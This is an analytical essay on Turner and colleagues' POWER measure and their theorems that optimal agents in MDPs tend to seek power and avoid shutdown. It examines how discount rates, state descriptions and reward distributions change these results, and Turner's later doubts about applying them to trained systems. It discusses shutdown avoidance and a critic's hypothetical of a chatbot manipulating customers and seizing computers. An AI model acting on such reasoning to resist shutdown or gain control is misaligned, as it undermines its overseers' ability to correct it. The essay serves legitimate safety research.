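The agent from the earlier example gets 0.6 in the shutdown state, 1 in the upper-right state and 0 elsewhere. At $\gamma=0.5$ it shuts itself down. An agent with $\gamma^*=0.9$ behaves identically in every state if it gets 0.12 for shutdown, 0.2 for upper right, −0.8 for the right entry and for lower right, −0.48 for the start and 0 for the left-room states. An observer who sees the agent shut down can't tell whether it is impatient or dislikes the states on the way to the upper-right state. If the observer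 knew the original rewards, the shutdown would show that $\gamma$ is at most 0.6.

The analyst could put probabilities on several discount rates and average the results, but giving the result for each rate is more informative because an average can hide a large disagreement. Suppose $\gamma$ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.9. P's average POWER is then only about 0.01 higher than Q's, even though P leads by 0.22 at the lower rate and Q leads by 0.19 at the higher one.

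The analyst can rank two states without knowing the agent's horizon when one state's options include the other's. Tarsney's model in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* has no discount rate, because the agent cares only about the final outcome. His results therefore apply most directly to agents that don't care how they reach that outcome.

In other cases, the choice of discount rate can't be separated from the choice of reward distribution. Replacing every reward function in $\mathcal{D}$ with its counterpart $R'$ gives a new distribution $\mathcal{D}'$. Substituting the formula for $R'$ into the definition of POWER shows that

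$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}'}(s,\gamma^*)=\frac{1-\gamma^*}{1-\gamma}\,\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)$$

for every state, so the ranking stays exactly the same. For example, P ranks above Q at $\gamma=0.5$ under uniform IID rewards, and a suitable distribution puts P above Q at $\gamma=0.9$ as well. That distribution can't be IID, because Q leads at 0.9 under every IID distribution in which rewards vary.

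## How the layout and description of the environment change the ranking

Adding a door between the two rooms changes what the agent can do, while counting both states of the right room as one changes only the model. Either change can reorder states by POWER, even if rewards stay uniform and IID and the discount rate stays the same. Inspecting the building can settle a disagreement about doors, but not about which situations count as separate states.

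### Doors, breakages and chance

Suppose the builder adds a one-way door from the lower-left state to the lower-right one. With $\gamma$ near 1, the lower-left state's POWER rises from 0.583 to 0.765, because an agent there can now settle in either room. The lower-right state's POWER stays at 0.667, so the lower-left state now ranks higher. In that limit, no reward distribution can give the lower-right state more POWER than the lower-left one, because the lower-left state's long-run options now include all of the lower-right state's. If the door opens both ways, both states have a POWER of 0.765.

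Irreversible steps matter for the same reason. Turner and colleagues mention a robot moving through a room with a vase. Suppose the robot can settle in any of five spots and can break the vase but not mend it. It then has ten possible resting states while the vase is whole and five once it is broken. With $\gamma$ near 1, the robot's POWER is 10/11 (0.909) before the vase breaks and 5/6 (0.833) after. A robot that could also mend the vase would have the same POWER whether or not the vase was broken.

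Chance can cancel the advantage of having more options. Suppose a junction leads to ten terminal states, but the agent reaches the one it chooses only with probability $q$ and otherwise ends up in one of the ten at random. The junction's POWER is $\frac{10}{11}q+\frac{1}{2}(1-q)$. A junction with three terminal states where the agent's choice always works has a POWER of 3/4, which is higher whenever $q$ is below about 0.61.

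Even slight randomness in the environment can stop the theorems from applying to a comparison. Suppose each choice at the junction with three terminal states has a 1% chance of landing the agent in a fourth. The junction's POWER falls only from 0.75 to 0.7475. But no relabelling of states can turn the certainty of staying shut down into a 99% chance of one state and a 1% chance of another, so the junction's long-run options no longer contain a copy of shutdown's, and Proposition 6.12 doesn't apply. Turner and colleagues leave such "almost similar" sets of options to future work.

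### The "game over" state in Pac-Man

Turner and colleagues apply their results to a position in Pac-Man where moving left kills the player and leads to the "game over" state. If the player moves in other directions, they can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes.

With uniform IID rewards, a dead player has a POWER of 1/2. A living player who can still settle on any of 1,000 different screens has a POWER of at least 1000/1001, or about 0.999, when $\gamma$ is near 1.

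The contrast between moving left and staying alive depends partly on the ghosts and partly on what the last screen shows. In the model, the "game over" state displays the final configuration, so dying in different corners of the maze leads to different terminal states. Moving left leads to only one of these, while a player who stays alive can still reach many others, as well as any outcomes in which the player survives.

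Suppose instead that every death led to the same blank screen, and that the ghosts were certain to catch the player eventually. At $\gamma=1$, every position would then have a POWER of 1/2, just as human lives that all end in the same death state have equal POWER. Staying alive would still raise POWER at lower discount rates, because the player would have some choice of screens before dying. The maze, the ghosts and the controls are the same in both versions.

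### Splitting and merging states

One could also try to give death more weight by splitting it into many terminal states. Several people told Turner that his results rested on subjective modelling decisions, a view he had once held himself. He addressed this objection with an extreme case, asking why we shouldn't model death by the red ghost as five googolplex different terminal states that merely look alike to us.

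Splitting a state raises POWER only if the agent can choose among the new states and their rewards can differ. Suppose shutting down starts a procedure that ends in one of ten permanent versions of shutdown. The agent's POWER at the start of the procedure depends on how the versions differ.

| Who chooses the version | Rewards of the ten versions | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Independent | 0.909 |
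| Chance | Independent | 0.500 |
| The agent | Always equal | 0.500 |

A Pac-Man player who moves left into a ghost can't affect what happens next. Adding five googolplex versions of that death would therefore not increase POWER unless the player could choose among them.

Two states can be merged only if they lead to the same merged states with the same probabilities, because the present state and action must still determine the probabilities of what comes next. A model of Pac-Man with a single "alive" state breaks this rule, because the risk of dying on the next move depends on where the ghosts are.

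The two-room environment passes the test. If the model records only which room the agent is in, each room becomes a terminal state, since the agent can never leave it. The left room, the right room and shutdown then all have the same POWER, 1/2. This merged model is a valid MDP, but it can't express goals that distinguish a room's upper state from its lower one.

Nothing comparable limits splitting. An analyst can always add another irrelevant detail to the state, and the result is still an MDP.

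### Dreamland

Thorstad uses this freedom against the argument that most goals favour avoiding shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

Thorstad argues from the theorem about which actions tend to be optimal, but POWER changes in the same direction. If Dreamland has $n$ states and the agent can stay in any of them as long as it likes, its POWER there under uniform IID rewards is $n/(n+1)$, which increases with $n$.

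| Number of dream states | POWER in Dreamland | POWER in the lower-right state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary shutdown) | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.667 |

With three or more dream states, Dreamland ranks above the right room at every discount rate.

A defender of the original argument could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland. Thorstad replies that the danger would then be easy to remove, because designers who can't get an agent to shut down could teach it about Dreamland, where it would count sheep and harm nobody.

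Alternatively, the defender could say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the dream states are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but he thinks it abandons the counting argument. If an agent would treat a huge network much as it treats a single shutdown state, we can infer little about whether it will avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

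In terms of POWER, the defender's answer replaces IID rewards with correlated ones. Suppose that all the dream states share a single draw with probability $q$ and have independent draws otherwise. POWER in Dreamland is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}q+\tfrac{n}{n+1}(1-q)$$

If the right room's two rewards stay independent, the right room ranks above a ten-state Dreamland when $q$ exceeds 16/27, or about 0.59. If $q$ is at least 2/3, Dreamland cannot overtake the right room, however many dream states it has.

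The defender can also object that Dreamland is described in more detail than the rooms. Suppose the ten dream states are ten settings of a computer's memory. If the right room contained the same computer, the agent there could combine each setting with either of two positions, giving it 20 states to choose from and a POWER of 20/21, compared with Dreamland's 10/11. Describing everything at the same level of detail therefore favours places where the agent controls more things, even for agents that care only about the computer, for which the two places are equally good.

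I think — no formula for POWER can say which differences matter to an agent.

 

A defender who gives up IID rewards therefore needs evidence about what goals agents are likely to have. It may be reasonable to expect few agents to care how many sheep they have counted. But an agent built to prove theorems could value the contents of a computer's memory more than anything in the two rooms, and a large Dreamland might suit it very well.

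### States that record the whole history

One reader raised a more general objection in comments on a draft of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report on existential risk from power-seeking AI. The reader imagined a student who writes about every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog's contents, no two sequences of actions lead to the same state. The reader thought the same would happen in any sufficiently detailed model, such as one that records the position of every atom. IID POWER would then fail to distinguish the student's good positions from the bad ones.

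To see why, suppose that the agent has $b$ actions in every state, and that each action leads to a state it can't reach in any other way. The possible futures form a tree that branches $b$ ways at every step. After a fixed number of steps the branching stops, and the agent stays in its final state forever. Let $V_k$ be the optimal value of a state with $k$ steps left. Under IID rewards, it has the same distribution as

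$$r+\gamma\max\left(V_{k-1}^{(1)},\dots,V_{k-1}^{(b)}\right)$$

where $r$ is the present reward and the $b$ values in the brackets are independent copies of $V_{k-1}$. They are independent because the branches have no states in common. All final states have the same distribution of values, so all states one step earlier do too, and so on back to the start. POWER can therefore depend only on how many steps are left.

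In a tree with $b$ actions at each branching state, if rewards are uniform and $\gamma$ is near 1, a state with $k$ steps left has a POWER of $b^k/(b^k+1)$. With two actions and three steps, POWER falls from 8/9 at the start to 4/5, then 2/3, then 1/2, whatever the agent does. An endless tree would give every state the same POWER, but it would need infinitely many states, which the theory doesn't cover.

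Adding an action log to the two-room environment gives shutdown the same POWER as the left and right entries. Suppose the agent has three buttons in every state, with spare buttons repeating other moves, and the log records each press. The episode ends ten presses after the first one. Whichever of the three states the first press led to, the agent can still produce $3^{10}=59{,}049$ different logs, so each state has a POWER of about 0.99998 with $\gamma$ near 1. In shutdown the buttons only add to the log, but under IID rewards each log has its own independently drawn reward.

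Turner accepted the calculation but objected to the log because it keeps recording an agent's choices even after an explosion destroys the agent. A security camera could also record everything a robot does, but a destroyed robot can no longer affect the recording. The reader agreed that the argument doesn't apply where an agent can lose its influence over the environment.

That concession supports comparisons between life and death better than comparisons between rich and poor. A dead person has no more choices, so the tree stops branching. A rich person and a poor person can send the same range of commands to their muscles, and in an atom-by-atom model each command leads to a different arrangement of atoms. So IID POWER would rank the two equally if they had the same number of steps left, although most people would say the rich person has more power.

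### The dispute over who fixes the model

Turner's main reply was that analysts can't choose the states freely. Designers give an agent an encoding of its observations, such as camera images or game screens, and of its actions, such as numbers sent to motors. These encodings and the way the environment behaves determine the MDP, provided that each observation and action fix the probabilities of the next observation. The claim that the red ghost's "game over" state is really five googolplex states is then a factual claim about the encoding, and it is false for Pac-Man.

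Another commenter answered that this only moves the subjective decision to the choice of architecture. He suggested that designers face a trade-off between a simple model with few states and the detail needed for good performance, so acceptable models might resemble one another. Turner replied that which architecture people will actually use to build agents is an empirical question, even if nobody knows the answer yet. He found it plausible that the encoding makes little difference in practice, but he did not claim to have shown it.

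His reply works well for a game program whose code is available. It is less useful for a future system, because a forecaster has to guess the encoding as well as the goals. It also doesn't always remove history from the model. A single camera image rarely determines the probabilities of what a robot will see next, since it leaves out whatever is behind the robot. A standard remedy is to define the state as everything the agent has observed and done so far, but then different sequences of actions again lead to different states.

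The critic's example of a sales chatbot raises this problem. The natural state is the text of the conversation so far. If the state also includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer closes the browser window, the possible conversations form a uniform tree, and IID POWER depends only on how many messages are left.

Turner agreed and saw nothing wrong with the result. Nothing in the world can change this chatbot's ability to add text, so most goals about the text give it no reason to prefer one kind of message to another. The critic replied that a very capable chatbot, rewarded for the customer's payments, might manipulate the customer, seize computers and stop anyone from interfering. Turner answered that this was a single goal, whereas instrumental convergence concerns what most goals favour. He added that if the model allowed for someone switching the chatbot off, the tree would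 no longer be uniform, which would change POWER.

The critic then proposed weighting each goal by the chance of meeting an AI system that pursues it, which would favour goals with short descriptions. Turner had no objection to using such a distribution in POWER. They agreed on what IID POWER is in a uniform tree, but disagreed about whether its failure to single out any position is a defect of the measure or a correct result for that environment.

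The chatbot's POWER depends on whether rewards are assigned to transcripts or to what the customer does. Suppose the chatbot sends two messages, each friendly or rude. After a friendly first message, the second determines whether the customer buys something or goes on browsing. After a rude first message, the customer leaves before reading the second. If each complete transcript has an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, POWER is 2/3 after either opening, because two transcripts remain possible. If rewards depend only on whether the customer buys, browses or leaves, POWER is still 2/3 after the friendly opening but only 1/2 after the rude one.

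### Goals about whole histories

Turner later reached a related result using utility functions that assign a number to a complete history, rather than adding up rewards for states.

An agent sees an image of four black-and-white pixels. At each of 50 steps, it can flip one pixel or leave the image alone. If its first action is to flip the first pixel, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards affects what appears. This is a slightly modified version of Turner's example, which had no option to leave the image alone. Suppose each possible outcome's utility is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The table compares dying on the first step with flipping the second pixel.

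| What utility depends on | Outcomes available after dying | Outcomes available after surviving | Average best utility (dying, surviving) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final image, and whether the agent is alive | 1 | 16 | 0.500, 0.941 |
| The whole sequence of images | 1 | $5^{49}$ | 0.500, almost 1 |
| The whole sequence of images and actions | $5^{49}$ | $5^{49}$ | Equal, both almost 1 |

The number $5^{49}$ is about $1.8\times10^{34}$. Counting whole sequences of images greatly increases the advantage of surviving, because the living agent can vary every image and the dead agent can't vary any. Counting actions as well removes the advantage completely, because a dead agent's actions still make its history different even though they don't change the image.

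In the last case, every sequence of 50 actions is equally likely to be the best one. Turner concluded that optimal behaviour under such utilities would tend to look like random twitching. A utility function over action sequences can make any sequence optimal by giving 1 to that sequence and 0 to everything else. Goals about states are harder to fit to arbitrary behaviour. Turner challenged his critic to write a reward function over Pac-Man screens that makes a farsighted player begin by circling the maze counterclockwise. Such functions exist but are not easy to find, whereas the task is trivial if the reward function is defined over a log of the player's actions.

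### Matching the rewards to the description

Adding detail to the states need not change POWER if the reward distribution changes with it. Let $h(s)$ be the plain state that corresponds to a detailed state $s$, and suppose that the added detail has no effect on which plain states come next. Give every detailed state the reward of its plain counterpart, and call the resulting distribution $\mathcal{D}_h$. The agent then has the same rewards within reach as before, so

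$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}_h}(s,\gamma)=\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(h(s),\gamma)$$

If $\mathcal{D}$ is IID over the plain states, $\mathcal{D}_h$ isn't IID over the detailed ones, because all the detailed versions of a plain state share one reward. Turner pointed out that translating the original goals into the model with the action log produces goals that ignore the log, and that these still favour avoiding shutdown if the original goals did. Uniform IID rewards over the detailed states are a different assumption about what agents want, even though the name is the same.

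Conversely, an analyst can replace a ten-state Dreamland with a single shutdown state whose reward is distributed like the best of ten uniform draws. That state has a POWER of 10/11, the same as Dreamland. A critic who objected to the ten dream states as artificial would therefore have to object equally to the raised reward.

Counting over orbits doesn't avoid the problem, because the description of the environment determines which states can be permuted. Among goals that reward a single state, two favor the lower-right state for every one that favors ordinary shutdown. When the alternative is a ten-state Dreamland, ten goals favor Dreamland and two favor the lower-right state.

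The share of goals that must ignore added detail to preserve the original ranking depends on where the detail is added. In the two-room environment with an action log, suppose that a goal ignores the log with probability $p$ and otherwise gives every detailed state an independent reward. Goals of the second kind add equally to the POWER of shutdown and of the right entry, so the right entry leads shutdown by $p/6$, which is small for small $p$ but positive whenever $p$ is. Dreamland adds detail to only one branch, so a small share of goals that ignore the detail isn't enough there. With ten dream states, the right room regains its lead only if more than 59% of goals treat all the dream states alike.

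## Why higher POWER need not mean the likelier choice

POWER measures how well an agent could do from a state, averaged over its possible goals. To predict which action the agent will take, one needs to know how many of those goals favour each action. Turner and colleagues call this an action's optimality probability:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a,\gamma)=\Pr_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left(\text{some optimal policy for }R\text{ at }\gamma\text{ takes }a\text{ in }s\right)$$

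POWER is a mean and optimality probability is a frequency, so a few goals with large gains can raise POWER without making an action much more likely to be optimal. Suppose an agent chooses between two terminal states, left and right, and has one of ten equally likely goals. Nine goals give a reward of 0.1 on the left and 0 on the right. The tenth gives 0 on the left and 1 on the right. The right state has a POWER of 0.10 and the left state has 0.09, so going right seeks more POWER, but it is optimal for only one goal in ten.

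Doubling the tenth goal's rewards would double the right state's POWER but wouldn't change any agent's choice. Optimality probability therefore doesn't require putting different goals on a common scale or keeping rewards between fixed limits. However, it gives the same weight to a goal for which one action is barely better as to a goal for which the choice matters enormously.

### Trade school and college

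Reaching a high-POWER state can also require a detour. Turner explains this in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a follow-up to his 2019 post on the theorems, with an example that Rohin Shah suggested. A student can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third career. Trade school graduates can also go on to college.

All three careers are open to a student at trade school, but only two are open to a student at college. If career rewards are uniform and IID and $\gamma$ is near 1, trade school has a POWER of 3/4 and college has 2/3. Yet for two thirds of goals, the best career is one of the two open from college, and a student with such a goal does best to go straight to college because trade school would delay that career.

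According to the post, a researcher objected that instrumental convergence shouldn't depend on where the agent starts, presumably because agents should seek powerful states from anywhere. Turner replied that this is usually but not always true. A student who has not yet chosen a school already has access to all three careers, so the extra option at trade school is useful only to someone who wants the trade career.

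The two-thirds figure applies when only careers have rewards. If the two schools also have independent uniform rewards, some students will go to trade school for its reward before moving on to college. With $\gamma$ near 1, trade school is then the best first step for half of all goals.

### The same result with IID rewards

Turner and colleagues prove that the two measures can disagree even when rewards are IID across states. The environment below reproduces the numbers in their proof.

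A traveller can go north to an inn or northeast to a crossroads. At the inn, the traveller can stay forever or walk on to the crossroads. The crossroads leads to two towns, and the traveller stays in whichever one they choose. Rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution, and $\gamma$ approaches 1.

| First step | POWER of the next state | Probability that the step is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| North, to the inn | 3/4 | 1/3 |
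| Northeast, to the crossroads | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The three places to settle are equally likely to have the highest reward. Grouping the goals by their best place to settle shows where the difference in POWER comes from.

| Best place to settle | Share of goals | Average long-run reward from the inn | Average long-run reward from the crossroads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inn | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| One of the towns | 2/3 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
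| All goals together | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |

The inn's lead in POWER comes entirely from the third of goals that make it the best place to settle. For the other two thirds, the inn and the crossroads are equally good in the long run, but a traveller who goes through the inn spends one step there instead of in a better town. For each of these goals, the direct route is therefore optimal once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1.

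This small loss matters because Turner and colleagues define optimality probability at $\gamma=1$ as a limit. If only the long-run average counted, going north would be optimal for every goal, because the traveller can still settle anywhere after reaching the inn.

With uniform IID rewards, the disagreement occurs for any $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1, not only when the agent is extremely patient. The inn's POWER is $\frac{2}{3}+\frac{\gamma^2}{12}$ and the crossroads' POWER is always 2/3, so going north seeks more POWER. But the probability that going north is optimal is $\frac{1}{2}-\frac{\gamma}{6}$, so it is optimal for fewer than half of goals.

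In an appendix titled "Seeking POWER can be a detour", Turner and colleagues use such an environment to reject the idea that optimal policies seek POWER by definition. Elsewhere in the paper, they trace the disagreement to the difference between "median" and mean optimal value. For each goal, the difference in value is the value of going north, to the inn, minus the value of going northeast, along the direct route. Most goals slightly favour the direct route, so the median difference is negative, but the remaining goals favour the inn by much more, which makes the average POWER difference positive.

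A traveller who had to take the first step before learning the goal should go north. The inn would be a detour for most goals, but the delay would reduce the reward only slightly, and going to the crossroads would permanently rule out the inn. POWER is the right measure for that traveller, while optimality probability describes travellers who already know their goal.

Readers of *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* suggested other reasons to seek power. One proposed that a well-connected position may be safer for an agent with an inaccurate map, because the agent can probably still reach its destination if one route turns out to be closed. Another asked about agents with limited foresight, and Turner agreed that gaining power is a good heuristic for an agent that can plan only a few steps ahead. But his theorems concern an agent that computes the best policy for the whole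 environment, even if a low $\gamma$ makes it care little about distant rewards.

### A skewed reward distribution

In the inn example, the state with more POWER is a detour for most goals. When Turner rewrote his 2019 post, he gave a counterexample without a detour. The agent can go up to a glade, where it must stay forever, or go right to an oasis. The oasis leads to a rock, and from there the agent chooses between mountains and a house, then stays at the one it picks. It can't go back.

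Each state's reward is an independent draw with the cumulative distribution $F(x)=x^2$ on $[0,1]$. High rewards are more common than low ones, and the distribution has a longer tail on the low side, which statisticians call negative skew. At $\gamma=0.12$, the oasis has a POWER of about 0.683 and the glade has 0.667. Going up is optimal when

$$R(\text{glade})\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)R(\text{oasis})+\gamma(1-\gamma)R(\text{rock})+\gamma^2\max\left(R(\text{mountains}),R(\text{house})\right)$$

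Turner puts the probability of this at about 91%, as does an earlier version of the paper by Turner and colleagues, but the formula gives about 51%. A probability of 91% isn't plausible because the oasis reward has 88% of the weight on the right-hand side and is as likely to exceed the glade's reward as to fall below it. The counterexample still works, but by a much smaller margin.

To see why going up has any advantage, call the right-hand side $Y$. A single draw is at least $y$ with probability $1-y^2$, so going up is optimal with probability

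$$1-\mathbb{E}[Y^2]=1-\left(\mathbb{E}[Y]\right)^2-\text{Var}(Y)$$

Averaging several independent draws reduces the variance of $Y$, which makes going up more likely to be optimal. A single draw has a mean of 2/3 but a median of about 0.71, so it exceeds its mean more than half the time. An average of several draws tends to be closer to the mean, so a single draw is more likely to exceed that average.

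The choice between the mountains and the house has the opposite effect, because it raises the mean of $Y$. That increase is proportional to $\gamma^2$, so it is very small when $\gamma$ is low, while the fall in variance is roughly proportional to $\gamma$. As $\gamma$ rises, this choice matters more and going right becomes more likely to be optimal.

| Discount rate | Going up is optimal, $F(x)=x^2$ | Going up is optimal, uniform rewards |
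|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 50.9% | 49.8% |
| 0.21 | 51.1% | 49.3% |
| 0.5 | 49.1% | 45.8% |
| Near 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Under the skewed distribution, going up is the more likely choice only when $\gamma$ is below about 0.43, and its probability never reaches 52%. The example therefore rules out a general theorem, but it doesn't show that optimal agents often have a strong tendency to avoid POWER.

The theorem it ruled out was one that Turner had once thought he had. His 2019 post originally claimed without qualification that optimal policies tend to seek power. Shah and Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, pointed out that he had misinterpreted one of his results. That result related the amount that a set of possible futures contributes to POWER to the probability that those futures are optimal. But an option's contribution to POWER is

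$$\text{probability that it is best}\times\text{average reward when it is best}$$

so the probability is already part of the contribution. The result was correct but, in Turner's words, "a bit tautological". He softened the claim, though he still thought there was "a pretty good chance" of proving that agents tend to move from any given state towards states with more control over the future. The glade example shows that this isn't true in general. It doesn't depend on the details of POWER either, since any reasonable measure should rank a state with a choice ahead of it above a state with none.

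### When the two measures agree

Turner and colleagues identify a common situation in which POWER-seeking and optimality do tend to go together. Two actions lead the agent to separate sets of long-run outcomes, and one set contains a relabelled copy of the other. At $\gamma=1$, the action leading to the larger set tends both to seek more POWER and to be optimal. The optimality result, Theorem 6.13, also requires that the agent's other possible long-run outcomes share no states with those in the two sets, ignoring any outcome that is never the only best choice.

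The inn and the crossroads don't form such a fork, because a traveller can reach the towns through either. If a landslide closes the road between them, the inn's POWER falls from 3/4 to 1/2, while the crossroads' POWER stays at 2/3. Going northeast is still optimal for two thirds of goals, so the two measures then agree. The landslide doesn't change any traveller's best first step, because anyone heading for a town was already better off going there directly.

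Separate outcomes matter because a patient agent has to take the branch that leads to its best long-run outcome. If both branches lead there, the choice depends on delays and on rewards along the way, which do not affect POWER at $\gamma=1$.

At the start of the two-room environment, every pair of actions forms a suitable fork. The figures below are for uniform IID rewards and $\gamma$ near 1.

| Action at the start | POWER of the next state | Probability that the action is optimal |
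|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0.500 | 23.5% |
| Go left | 0.583 | 29.4% |
| Go right | 0.667 | 47.1% |

The difference can be larger when one branch has many more outcomes. Turner gives a Tic-Tac-Toe position in which five of the available moves end the game and another keeps five final boards reachable. The opponent's replies are fixed, and the agent keeps receiving the reward of the final board. For a very patient agent with IID rewards, continuing the game is optimal with probability 50%, compared with 10% for each move that ends it. If the rewards are uniform, POWER is 5/6 after continuing and 1/2 after ending the game.

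For some forks, Turner and colleagues prove a result that holds at every discount rate, Proposition 6.9. It requires the copy to match everything that happens after an action, including states the agent only passes through. It also limits how the agent can return to the fork or reach the same states by other routes. The choice between left and right in the two-room environment meets these conditions, so going right is at least as likely to be optimal as going left at any $\gamma$ and under every IID distribution. When $\gamma$ is near 0, the two are equally likely to be optimal because the agent considers little beyond the rewards of the two entries.

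These results apply to most distributions in an orbit, but a particular structured distribution can be an exception. In the ten-goal example, the left and right terminal states form a fork, and each state is a copy of the other. POWER is still higher after going right, but going left is optimal for nine of the ten goals. Under IID rewards there are no such exceptions, and at a suitable fork the action with the larger set of outcomes leads to at least as much POWER and is at least as likely to be optimal.

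Turner and colleagues expect such forks to be fairly common in environments with irreversible actions. Away from a fork, Theorem 6.13 describes where agents tend to end up but not how they get there. For example, a robot that maximizes only its long-run average reward will tend not to stay forever in one spot in the middle of a room, but it may well cross that spot on its way somewhere else. Shutdown is different if it is a terminal state, because the robot can't pass through it. If the robot could settle in at least two other states instead, most permutations of its goal make it optimal to avoid shutdown altogether.

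## Turner's caveats about trained systems

The theorems describe agents that always take the best action for a given reward function. Engineers instead train a neural network by adjusting its parameters until it behaves well in training situations, then use it in situations that may be quite different. Turner now considers the difference between trained networks and optimal agents far more important than he did when he wrote the paper.

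### How Turner's view changed

In 2021, Turner and colleagues cautioned that agents in many real tasks can't observe the full state and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They also wrote that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power. Still, they expected the main conclusions to carry over, because reinforcement learning researchers are trying to make learned policies closer to optimal. They conjectured that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents around them.

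Turner argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward changes a network during training but does not necessarily become what the trained network pursues. His own paper had relied on the opposite assumption, that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals. Turner and colleagues state this assumption in a footnote added to a later version of the paper. They consider it roughly true in some cases, such as a chess program rewarded only for winning, and untrue in others.

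Turner and Tadepalli's sequel to the paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power*, appeared at NeurIPS the same year and dropped the requirements of optimal policies and full observability. Turner found the new theorems beautiful and thought they had a chance of applying to realistic training, unlike the originals. But he had been reluctant to announce them because he thought the usual worries about "utility maximization" were subtly misguided and feared that another theorem would make matters worse. He said the first paper treated reward as the agent's target "super strongly" and the sequel did so less.

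On 16 May 2023, Turner added a note calling *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* practically irrelevant to alignment. He still considered the post beautiful and "correct in its narrow technical claims", but called its picture of reward functions "cripplingly unrealistic". He expected it to harm the intuitions of readers who hadn't absorbed his essay on reward.

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a March 2024 post about existential risk, Turner (2024) extended his criticism from his own work to the field, arguing that AI alignment research rests partly on confused ideas. He worried that people in Washington were basing policy proposals on unsound arguments. He remained concerned about people deliberately building autonomous agents, misuse by states and the centralization of power. But he considered the claim that language models would become an existential threat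 without anyone directing them towards large-scale tasks poorly supported. By September 2024 he was less pessimistic about the technical problem of alignment, and most of the risk he still saw came from misuse.

Turner has not withdrawn the mathematics. He is still proud of the first paper and thinks it was well written within its scope. He also thinks the sequel's results are informative about decision-makers that "care about things", meaning those that choose an action by its consequences, such as how many diamonds it will produce. He objects to drawing conclusions about trained systems from the theorems, because trained policies aren't optimal, the reward used in training needn't become the agent's goal, and a distribution over reward functions isn't the distribution of goals that training produces.

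### Agents that fall short of the optimum

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, told Turner in an online discussion that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. He argued that the optimal policy for a human being would be the best possible arrangement of neurons for reproduction. People who had it would probably be born knowing enormous amounts of information, but we can learn nothing from this about how actual people behave. Ngo also said that he knew almost nothing about optimal play in the video game StarCraft, yet could still make useful predictions about AlphaStar, a system that plays it.

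Turner compared his approach to modelling a cow as a sphere and then considering which differences from real cows matter. He also argued that the results about shutdown should hold for imperfect agents. For a randomly chosen reward function, people can usually think of something better than being switched off, so a superintelligent agent should be able to as well. In a later note, Turner wrote that Ngo had been "very right" about optimal policies. He called his failure to listen a serious error that had made his work much less impactful.

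The specific argument about shutdown holds up better than this concession might suggest. Suppose an agent in the lower-right state of the two-room environment identifies the better of its two resting places with probability $q$ and otherwise picks one at random. With uniform IID rewards and $\gamma$ near 1, its average reward is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}q+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)=\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{q}{6}$$

Shutdown gives 1/2. The agent therefore does better in the right room on average if it has any skill at all.

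Ignorance can change a ranking when it affects one branch more than another. To measure this, Turner and colleagues replace the optimal policy with $\text{pol}(R,\gamma)$, the best policy the agent knows for reward function $R$:

$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}\left[\lim_{\gamma^*\to\gamma}(1-\gamma^*)\,V_R^{\text{pol}(R,\gamma)}(s',\gamma^*)\right]$$

The average is over reward functions $R$ drawn from $\mathcal{D}$ and over the next state $s'$ the agent reaches by following its known policy from $s$. The factor $1-\gamma^*$ puts a steady reward of 1 on the same scale as before. If the agent knows an optimal policy for every reward function, the formula gives ordinary POWER.

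In the earlier example with five terminal states, the left branch leads to two and the right branch to three, but two of the three on the right each require a rare action that the agent is unlikely to find. The table gives each branch's value under uniform IID rewards at $\gamma=1$, for an agent that already knows how to navigate the left branch.

| What the agent knows about the right branch | Left | Right |
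|---|---|---|
| Neither rare action | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| One rare action | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Both rare actions | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The left branch loses its lead as soon as the agent finds one of the rare actions.

If the agent were equally unskilled on both branches, their order wouldn't reverse. If it reached its preferred terminal state with probability $q$ on either branch and otherwise ended up in one of that branch's terminal states at random, the left would be worth $1/2+q/6$ and the right $1/2+q/4$, so the right would be worth more for any positive $q$.

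Even a comparison that holds under every reward distribution can fail for an imperfect agent. In the earlier example, a station that serves all of a bus stop's towns and more can't have less POWER than the bus stop. Suppose, though, that a traveller can read the bus timetable but has to board trains at random. If the bus stop serves two towns and rewards for the towns are uniform IID, this traveller's expected reward is 2/3 from the bus stop and only 1/2 from the station.

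The variant for imperfect agents thus gives sensible answers, but to use it, an analyst has to know which policy the agent would follow for each possible goal. For a future AI system, that is close to what the analyst was trying to predict.

### Retargetable decision-makers

In their sequel, Turner and Tadepalli avoid some of this difficulty by considering only how an agent's choices respond when someone changes its goal. They call a decision-making process retargetable if changing a parameter, such as a utility function, can redirect its choices from one set of outcomes to another. Turner's examples include agents that usually but not always choose the best option, agents that minimize expected utility, and satisficers, which accept any option that is good enough.

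To see why optimality isn't essential, suppose an agent chooses between shutdown, the lower-right state and the upper-right state. Their utilities are 1, 0.6 and 0 in some order. Shutdown has each utility in two of the six possible orders.

| Decision rule | Chance of shutdown if its utility is 1 | If 0.6 | If 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
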